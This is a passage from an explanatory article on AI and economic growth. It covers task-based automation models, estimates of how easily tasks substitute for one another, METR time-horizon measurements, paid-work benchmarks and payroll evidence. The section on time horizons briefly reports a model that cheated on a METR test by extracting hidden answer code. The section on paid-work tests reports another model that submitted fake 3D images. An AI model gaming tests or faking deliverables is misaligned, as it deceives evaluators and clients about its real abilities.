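For the car industry, they asked for a list of 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today, and that people could in principle do, such as assembling engines or installing windshields. They then asked how far the industry had automated each task at ten-year intervals from 1957 to 2017, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

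For private business as a whole, the answers put Φ at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People's share of tasks therefore fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, which implies an average automation rate of:

ln(0.67 / 0.19) / 73 = 1.7% a year

The paper reports the same rate, which was fairly steady at 1.6% a year up to 1975, 1.9% from 1975 to 2000, and 1.7% since. If it continued, the share of tasks that people do would halve about every 40 years.

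The table shows the results by sector. The last column gives the share of TFP growth that the economy would have lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks in the first year.

| Sector | Period | Automation rate per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year (at least) | TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
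| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The 87% figure comes from imagining that machines kept improving after 1950 but could do only the tasks they already did. By Baumol's logic, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing to growth. The loss is smaller in agriculture, partly because capital's share was much higher to begin with. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the old machines at the same pace, although they would probably have changed direction if nobody could use machines for anything new.

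The weakest part of the evidence is ChatGPT's estimate of automation. The published prompt for the car industry still asks for the fraction of farms that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the prompt for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. They also find that if the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people drops to 0.1 points in private business, and the lower bound in software is negative. Changing σ matters less, but still considerably. The 87% becomes 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5. A figure of 134% would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation.

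The task lists also leave out anything people began doing after 1950, so the data don't include Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks. If people do most of those tasks, the human share of all tasks has fallen by less than 1.7% a year.

### Unlimited software

Jones's 2026 essay applies the same reasoning to AI for a wider audience. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Desktop computer users have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones suggested that ideas keep getting harder to find, so each great invention was needed just to keep growth from slowing. AI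 might only be the next such invention, though Jones regards that as the worst case and expects AI to have a larger effect.

The essay's main example is unlimited software. If machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks today, which is 2% for software. Jones's gain of about 2% corresponds to σ = 0.5. With the paper's value of 0.3, the gain is only 0.9%. Cognitive work has a much larger share. Jones and Tonetti assume it accounts for half of labor income, or a third of GDP, for which the formula gives a gain of about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, cites the same figure as a reason to expect modest growth for some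 time.

| Tasks that machines do in unlimited amounts | Share of spending | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The formula understates these gains because it leaves the replaced workers idle. With σ at 0.3 and the same capital, output would rise by 48% instead of 19% if all cognitive workers moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there.

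However, if the cognitive workers joined the other workers, everyone would earn 63% less than before, at least until investment caught up. If they stayed idle, the other workers would earn 78% more, because their work would be scarcer relative to everything else.

### Two simulations

The infinite-software example doesn't address timing, so Jones and Tonetti add a research sector. The economy spends part of its output on research, the resulting ideas make machines more productive, firms automate more tasks, and higher output funds more research. They call this loop a flywheel. Ideas also make people slightly more productive in their tasks, by about 0.5% a year at the start, a number Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

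They simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy behaves as the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017, with machines improving 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

| | AI continues the past | The whole economy resembles computers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth of income per person | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
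| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth at about twice the usual US rate, so its dates are best read as years from the start. An explosion "around 2060" means one about 40 years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, which has not happened yet.

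How the flywheel behaves depends on a measure of its strength, F, which is roughly:

F = (people's improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of total output

If F is above 1, each round of growth causes a larger one and output eventually explodes. If F is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate. The paper's calibration gives 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. Even 0.95 implies that growth would eventually reach 19% a year if population grew by 1% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is still only 2.5% after half a century. By the rough formula, raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.8% would push F above 1. The long-run forecast is therefore very sensitive to small changes in the automation rate, but the forecast for the next few decades barely depends on whether F is above or below 1.

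The numbers have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the lead of machines over people at 5 points a year or more, and by March they had lowered it to 3. Jones's May slides show slightly faster growth than the March paper in the first simulation and considerably faster growth in the second. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that discusses a later draft that sets σ at 0.2, puts growth in the fast simulation at 13% by 2040. The basic contrast between a slow acceleration and a delayed explosion has not changed.

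### What the simulations imply for workers

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people always keep 3%, or people's share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. In the first simulation, growth is almost identical in all three cases for 75 years. People could therefore learn almost nothing from growth statistics about which future was coming, although the three differ completely for workers.

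Wages follow from the model's formulas. If h is what one person can produce in a task, then:

w = A · h · (labor share / (1−Φ))^(1/(1−σ))

The fraction in brackets is the average income from a human task divided by the average income from all tasks. In 2023 people received 58% of income for doing 19% of tasks, so the ratio was about 3. It rises with every task that machines take over. Wages therefore never collapse in this model, unlike in Korinek and Suh's, because firms adopt machines under the same condition as in Zeira's.

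| The last tasks | Labor share in the long run | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do all of them | Falls to zero | Grow only as fast as people's own productivity |
| People's share shrinks toward zero | Stays at about 64% | Grow as fast as output per worker |
| People always keep 3% | Rises toward 100% | Level off at about 30 times the 2023 wage, apart from people's own improvement |

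The middle row is the paper's baseline. If AI continues the past trend, wages are growing 2.5% a year by 2075 and the labor share is stable, though people do fewer and fewer tasks. If the whole economy resembles the computer industry, output explodes in this case too, and so do wages. When machines can do every task, by contrast, output explodes but wages fall far behind it. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar on an earlier draft, reports that automating every task would take about two centuries at the historical pace. At the computer industry's pace, the labor share would reach zero before 2060.

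Jones has questioned whether the labor share must vanish. In the San Francisco talk, Jones pointed out that a very productive AI might become so cheap that it earned little, while the bottleneck tasks that people still do commanded high prices. This argument holds only as long as people still do some of those tasks.

### The case for a faster transition

Critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but dispute the speed. Their best argument is that the simulations are calibrated to data that don't include a sudden break in the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti assume in the slow simulation that AI resembles past automation, and even in the fast one they use the computer industry's pace from the years before modern language models. At that pace, 4.2% a year, people's share of tasks would take 70 years to fall from 19% to 1%. Reaching 1% by 2035 would require about 25% a year. The flywheel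 speeds automation up over time, but from a starting point taken from history, so the simulations cannot show that a sudden break is unlikely.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the paper a very reasonable account of past growth but argues that data from earlier decades cannot reflect important news from the last three to five years. Little in the model is specific to AI. It assumes that new ideas improve machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where there is the most money to be made. The model's numbers support this. An average human task already earns three times as much as an average task, and if people's share of tasks shrank to 5% while they kept 64% of income, it would earn 13 times as much.

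Coey also notes that the model has no AI that improves AI and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), includes AI that improves AI by modeling software research as a separate sector with its own feedback loop. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating that research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a growth explosion within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. The gap between six years and forty comes largely from how the two models represent AI research, and neither historical growth data nor a count of automated tasks is enough to determine which representation is right.

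The other objection is that a general AI system, unlike a loom or a combine harvester, could remove many weak links at once. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning in one task began to carry over to others, and that the paper's data end too early to show the effect. Jones and Tonetti list work they expect people to keep doing for decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

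That forecast depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade. The post's evidence for this is mainly early demonstrations of robot dexterity and AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests. The evidence is much stronger for office work than for wiring. But the objection doesn't depend on that date. If one system can learn most of the remaining tasks, automation will come in large jumps whenever it comes, and a rate averaged over 73 years will be a poor guide to the timing.

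Jones answers that weak links have slowed even impressive technologies. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organized by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. This argument does not rest on doubts about AI's abilities. After an AI model solved in five minutes the kind of growth problem that takes Jones an hour or two at the whiteboard, Jones told the San Francisco audience that machines might do most cognitive tasks within a decade. Jones and Tonetti call their two simulations extremes and expect reality to fall between them. The published essay adds a stronger caveat, quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, that the perspective is "inherently speculative" and will probably prove wrong in many ways.

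The driving example is persuasive for work where mistakes can kill and every machine must be built and approved, but less so for computer work, where a company can start using a new system the day it is released. Jones also thinks weak links could bring the dangers of AI sooner than the benefits. Large gains require machines to strengthen nearly every link, but someone using AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one.

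Weak links can also be things other than human labor. Bayesian Investor expects growth after 2030 to run into limits such as energy, and Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources and slow political change. In the common formula, a task that machines do slowly limits output just as much as one that people do slowly. An economy held back by a shortage of power plants and slow building permits could grow modestly for decades after it stopped needing workers, so slow growth alone would not show that human labor still mattered.

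## What is known about how well tasks substitute for one another

The slow acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's simulations depends on a low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which they set at 0.3. Korinek and Suh mostly use 0.5, the simplest version of Zeira's model uses 1, and Nakamura and Zeira need a value above 1. Official statistics do not record tasks, so economists have to infer σ from a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

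### Two elasticities

The capital-labor elasticity measures by what percentage the ratio of capital to labor rises when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. Firms can respond to such a change in two ways. They can do more of the tasks that machines already do and fewer of those that people do, and σ determines how far this goes. They can also hand tasks over from people to machines. In the common formula, the ratio is:

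K/L = Φ/(1−Φ) · (w/R)^σ

Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the capital-labor elasticity as an upper bound on σ, because those estimates also include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise. Suppose σ is 0.3, machines do half of all tasks, and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital. If machines keep doing the same tasks, capital per worker rises by 2.9%. If firms also automate one more task in every hundred, it rises by 7.1%, and an economist who saw only the totals would report an elasticity of 0.72. Under full automation, people and machines are perfect substitutes in every task, so the capital-labor elasticity is infinite even if σ is 0.1.

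The bound depends on the assumption that a machine can fully replace a person within an automated task. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, give the example of a dance video, which requires dancing and the software to broadcast it. If people do all the dancing and computers do all the coding, only substitution between the two tasks matters. But if a task needs a person and a tool together in nearly fixed proportions, the measured elasticity could be lower than σ. Without data on individual tasks, researchers can only estimate a mixture of substitution within tasks and between them. Defining tasks more narrowly reduces the problem. Giving a lecture with slides takes a person and a projector, but projecting the slides takes only the projector.

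### The estimates

Even the capital-labor elasticity is hard to measure, because technology changes at the same time as wages. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) analyzes US data in which capital grew 1.7% a year faster than labor between 1987 and 2021, while wages grew 0.9% a year faster than the cost of capital. If technological change favored neither capital nor labor, the elasticity would be about 1.9. If automation was also pushing firms toward capital, the elasticity could be much lower. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that such data cannot separate the two explanations without a further assumption.

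Young estimates an elasticity of about 0.5 from 61 industries, assuming that shocks to capital's productivity are unrelated to shocks to labor's. Young calls this assumption heroic but finds that relaxing it around the estimated values changes the main conclusions little. At 0.5, the measured productivity of capital must have fallen by about 0.9% a year. Task models predict such a decline even if machines are not getting worse, because automation spreads the same capital over more tasks. The elasticity would have to be above 1.38 for there to be no decline, and nearly all published estimates are lower than that.

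*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey of those estimates, covering 3,186 of them from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 when each study has equal weight, close to the value of 1 that many economic models assume for convenience. But the less precise estimates tend to be larger, whereas chance alone would scatter them evenly on both sides of the true value. This suggests that researchers and journals have favored large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this publication bias lowers the average to 0.5.

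The average falls further, to 0.3, when Gechert and colleagues give more weight to the methods they prefer. They favor comparisons between industries over those between countries, and studies that use firms' demand for both capital and labor. The 95% confidence interval for this estimate extends to 0.6. Jones and Tonetti cite the 0.3, but 0.5 is the safer reading of the survey because Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best methods is subjective. Young cites another survey of 77 studies of the United States, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87.

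The level at which researchers measure also matters. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compare US manufacturing plants in places with different wages and find an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within plants. When wages rise, however, plants that rely on machines also gain customers from plants that rely on workers. In the simplest version of their model, the two effects combine as:

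elasticity for the whole sector = (1−χ) · elasticity within plants + χ · ε

Here ε is how strongly customers respond to prices, and χ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. For US manufacturing as a whole, the result is 0.5 to 0.7, with about a third of all substitution coming from shifts between plants. An economist showed in 1955 that, in theory, an economy could have an elasticity of 1 even if none of its plants could substitute at all. Task models describe whole economies, so estimates from single plants are too low to be an upper bound on σ.

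The elasticity also depends on the time horizon. When Oberfield and Raval let the available technology respond to wages, the elasticity lies somewhere between their main estimate and 1. This increase could come from inventors automating more tasks, in which case it would not imply a higher σ.

Two well-known estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are above 1. According to Oberfield and Raval, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated 1.25 in 2014 by comparing changes in capital prices across countries, and Thomas Piketty estimated 1.3 to 1.6 the same year. All three wanted to explain why labor's share of income had fallen. Cheaper or more plentiful capital is enough to explain the fall if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, more capital raises labor's share, so something else, such as automation, must have lowered it.

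The evidence mostly favors the lower values. Gechert and colleagues find that comparisons between countries tend to inflate the elasticity, and Oberfield and Raval find that faster capital accumulation cannot explain the fall in labor's share in US manufacturing. Even if 1.25 were correct, σ could be well below 1, because the estimate could include the effect of automating new tasks.

Estimates for digital capital, which resembles AI more closely than trucks or buildings do, conflict. Bontadini and colleagues, using data from nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, find an elasticity of substitution of 0.54 between all capital and labor, 0.82 between information technology and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* also uses European data but finds an elasticity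 with labor above 1 for information technology and intellectual property together, and below 1 for traditional capital. The two papers group the types of capital differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Bontadini and colleagues also point out that such figures underestimate the elasticity. A company that rents computing from a cloud provider usually records the cost as a current expense, so national accounts miss part of the capital it uses. The error grows as companies use more AI through the cloud.

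### What computers earn

Jones and Tonetti also find evidence that σ is below 1 in the share of income that goes to computers. In US private business, this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although companies now use far more computing power. If σ were above 1, both cheaper computing and the spread of computers to new tasks would have raised the share.

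This evidence does not show how far σ is below 1. With σ at 0.3, a tenfold fall in the price of computing should cut spending on the tasks computers already do by about 80%. Since 2000, computing has become much more than ten times cheaper, but computers' share of income has fallen by only 30%. Computers must have taken over many new tasks, and nobody knows how many.

The decline in computers' share of income does not extend to software. Jones and Tonetti's data came out in December 2024 and miss most of the AI investment boom. Bontadini and colleagues have figures through 2024 that include software and research on software and AI. The share of income going to these has risen sharply since 2017, mostly in the industries that produce software. In other industries, digital capital's share rose only modestly, though it rose more when Bontadini and colleagues counted payments for cloud services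 as income from capital.

More recent figures show even faster growth. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. If the two figures covered the same product, its price would have fallen by almost 90% a year while spending more than doubled. Bontadini and colleagues' experimental index of AI prices falls by only 38.5% a year, so estimates of the price decline are very uncertain.

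With σ below 1 and a fixed set of automated tasks, spending on AI should have fallen. But AI is spreading to new tasks, as computers did when their share was rising in the 1990s, and companies are buying compute before they know what it will earn. The spending boom is therefore compatible with a low σ but is not evidence for one. Better evidence would be a fall in AI's share of income while people continued to use more of it.

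### What σ decides and what it does not

Published estimates vary enough to be consistent with very different futures. The table uses formulas from earlier sections, with Korinek and Suh's parameters in the last column.

| σ | Output if machines did half of all work, by cost, in unlimited amounts | Long-run growth of output per worker if automation runs at 1% a year | Automation rate at which the labor share goes to zero |
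|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as high | 1.4% a year | 12.6% a year |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 10% | 1.8% |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the forecasts considerably, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 changes them far more. An economist who is confident only that σ is below 1 therefore knows little about how much growth to expect before full automation. The upper-bound argument reduces this uncertainty because it makes values near 1 less likely.

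In Korinek and Suh's model, σ does not affect the 18% automation rate above which wages collapse, or the collapse at full automation. A low σ can make wages very high before they collapse.

The share of automated tasks also does not determine who receives the income, even as it approaches 100%. Let x be the rate of automation and g the growth rate of effective capital per worker, which counts both the number of machines and their quality. By the common formula, when few human tasks remain, the ratio of capital's income to labor's grows at:

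(x − (1−σ) · g) / σ

With σ at 0.5 and g at 5% a year, the ratio falls by 1% a year if the automation rate is 2%, and rises by 1% a year if it is 3%. Machines end up doing almost every task in both cases, but capital's share of income falls to zero in the first and rises to 100% in the second.

In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, where machines learn from data that work generates, σ also helps determine whether automation becomes complete. Let η be the percentage by which 1% more data raises a machine's productivity in a task. The machine's output in that task is proportional to its productivity raised to the power σ, and this output generates more data. The amount of new data on each task is therefore proportional to the existing data raised to the power σ · η.

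If σ · η is at most 1, tasks with little data catch up and machines eventually do almost everything. Automation can stay partial if σ · η is above 1, because tasks with plenty of data then pull further ahead. Published estimates put σ between 0.3 and 0.7, so partial automation would require η to be above 1.4 at the highest estimate and above 3.3 at the lowest. A 1% increase in data would then have to raise productivity by more than 1%, which diminishing returns to data rule out. The estimates therefore imply full automation in the long run in this model. Wages stagnate while machines keep improving, so labor's share of income should go to zero.

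Farboodi and colleagues show that automation becomes complete at any elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) if a chain of data spillovers connects all tasks. A spillover occurs when data from one task also help machines with another. Weak connections can delay complete automation for a long time, with machines taking over a core of closely related tasks while people still do most other work.

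### Why past estimates may not apply to AI

The estimates come from modest changes in wages and capital costs, usually a few percent a year. Applying them to AI assumes that σ would stay the same if some tasks became thousands of times cheaper. The CES formula treats σ as constant, but the data include no price changes large enough to test this.

Companies might also reorganize production to eliminate some tasks. Online shops, for example, do not need anyone to arrange a window display. Bontadini and colleagues treat coordination as a separate task and warn that if AI changes how companies combine tasks, elasticities that are now below 1 could rise above 1. In one of their simulations, information technology gets 10% cheaper each year, its share of income falls to zero within 30 years, and labor's share rises. They caution that labor's gain could reverse if AI took over tasks that now require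 human judgment.

The estimates could also overstate how easily tasks substitute for one another. The forum post *Comment on Barnett 2025* criticizes a forecast that relies on a high elasticity of substitution between work that people can do remotely and work that they cannot. It argues that a measure of substitution in today's economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. Suppose remote and on-site work are easy to substitute, but all output also needs some maintenance, and half of the maintenance crews are idle. Data from this economy would show a high elasticity and no bottleneck. Once output doubled, a shortage of maintenance would stop further growth.

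A single σ may also be the wrong way to describe the economy. Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work implies that people can do without more of some tasks but not others, while the common formula uses the same σ for all tasks. An average σ of 0.5 could cover a few irreplaceable tasks and many that hardly matter. We also couldn't infer from it how easily compute can replace researchers inside AI companies.

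### What would settle the question

Measuring σ directly would require records that follow the same tasks for years, tracking each task's cost, how much of it the economy does, and whether people or machines do it. AI is now creating good opportunities to do this by making some tasks much cheaper within a few years. The table shows what should happen if the cost of one small task falls to a tenth and the rest of the economy stays the same.

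| σ | Amount of the task | Total spending on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times as much | Falls by 80% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | Falls by 50% |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times | Doubles |

These differences are large enough to show up even in rough data. Researchers could look for them in translation and programming. They would have to choose broad groups of tasks, since replacing one kind of programming with another is much easier than replacing programming with nursing. They would also need to separate the effect of lower costs on demand from other causes of changes in demand.

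Forecasting the last stage of automation requires knowing how well everything else can substitute for the tasks that people still do. The best evidence would come from industries where machines already do nearly all the work. If the remaining human tasks become much more expensive and customers keep buying about as much of them, those tasks are weak links. If customers or companies find ways to do without them, the economy could grow rapidly even if machines never learn to do them.

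## How fast tasks are being automated and whether people keep some for themselves

A low elasticity of substitution protects wages only while people still have tasks that machines cannot do. How long that lasts depends on how fast machines take over existing tasks and whether new tasks for people keep appearing. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to accelerate gradually from its historical pace, while in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Researchers infer the actual pace from income data, job titles, tests of AI systems and payroll records.

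### Displacement and new work since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) inferred the pace of automation from industry accounts. For each US industry, they calculated how much labor's share of income should have changed given changes in wages and capital costs, assuming a capital-labor elasticity of 0.8. They attributed the rest of the change to the mix of tasks, counting an unexplained fall in labor's share as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement.

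| Contribution to growth in total wages per person, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Total growth, including smaller effects | 2.5% | 1.33% |

For forty years, until 1987, displacement and reinstatement canceled out. Displacement then sped up and reinstatement slowed down, which together reduced the demand for labor by about 10% over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement reduced it by about 30%. But slower productivity growth explains more of the slowdown in total wage growth than the change in tasks does, accounting for almost 0.9 of the 1.2 percentage points lost.

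If an industry automates some tasks and adds others within the same five years, the method measures only the difference, so both effects may be larger than the table shows. The method can also overstate displacement, because it counts anything else that lowers labor's share, such as growing monopoly power, as displacement.

Besides new tasks, a shift of production toward industries where labor receives a larger share of income can also offset automation. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-powered reapers and harvesters helped cut labor's share of income in American farming from 33% to 17%. Farming was a third of the economy at the time, yet total demand for labor grew, partly because production shifted to industry, where workers received a much larger share. The growth of services since 1987 has not had a comparable effect, because labor's share in the growing service industries is close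 to its share in manufacturing.

In 2022, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared groups of workers instead of industries. They attributed 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to task displacement, which lowered the relative wages of groups that had specialized in routine work in fast-automating industries. Like their later study with Kong, this study explains relative wages but does not measure how much of the economy's work machines took over.

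The evidence on new work comes mainly from David Autor and colleagues, who identified job titles that the US Census Bureau added to its index each decade, such as wind turbine technician. They found that about six in ten workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940, which is equivalent to new specialties replacing about 1.2% of existing employment each year. That rate is substantial, but a job with a new title may not involve any new operations. A wind turbine technician climbs, tightens bolts and reads gauges, so the objection that new jobs only recombine old tasks applies here too.

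### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI's pace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR hires skilled people to do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the tasks to AI systems and fits a curve relating success to length. If t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls with length, a curve of this kind has the form:

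chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If b is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the system would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks but reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes. The 99% figure matters to an employer who wants to stop checking the work, but METR does not report it because measuring it would take many more tasks.

The time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish measured by how long those tasks take a person, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6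 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

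Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

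Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

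A time horizon of a week would not mean that AI can do every job made up of week-long tasks. METR points out that its human testers, like new hires, start with no knowledge of the project, whereas most professionals draw on years of context. The test tasks also come from a few technical fields and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically.

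The November update included some of this less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on this kind of work too. A year earlier, METR rated every model's evaluation designs "clearly below the bar," and it now rates the best model "borderline above the bar." The update included so few tasks of this kind that it is hard to tell how fast the gap is closing.

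Data from inside AI companies point to the same gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI finds for its own employees' work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam derives the benchmark horizons indirectly from a general index of AI capability. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks.

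### Tests on paid work

Paid projects come closer to the tasks in economists' models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 of them from freelancers on Upwork for their Remote Labor Index. The projects range from architectural design to video animation, and half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

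The best AI system produced passing work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. July's best system, Claude Fable 5, attempted only 218 of the projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Newer models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher. Part of the gain came from a second AI agent that checked each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections.

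The time a person took to complete a project did not predict how hard the project was for AI. This is a problem for converting time horizons into a share of automated tasks, which assumes that longer tasks are harder in every field. In Korinek and Suh's terms, human working time is a poor proxy for the computation a task requires.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of automation. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each attempt. At a success rate of 16%, a client who spent the full budget every time would pay about $930 per acceptable result. The client would also have to find the failures, which can take expertise. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images that a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model. AI reviewers could not replace human ones, because they overrated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold.

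The research organization Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task. The 65% score doesn't measure how much of the work machines can do. If a research plan meets two thirds of the criteria, a person still has to find and fix the rest, which may take almost as long as writing the plan.

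AI is also changing what clients ask people to do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and take more hours, and that clients are combining skills in new ways. This could be an early reinstatement effect, or clients with large projects may simply be more likely to mention AI. OpenAI and Upwork both have a commercial interest in the more hopeful explanation.

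### What payroll records show

If machines are already taking over many tasks, employers should need fewer people for some kinds of work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this decline in the records of ADP, a US payroll company. Their sample follows a fixed set of firms, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, ranked by how exposed their tasks are to AI.

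They found no widespread job losses. Since November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, employment has grown by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

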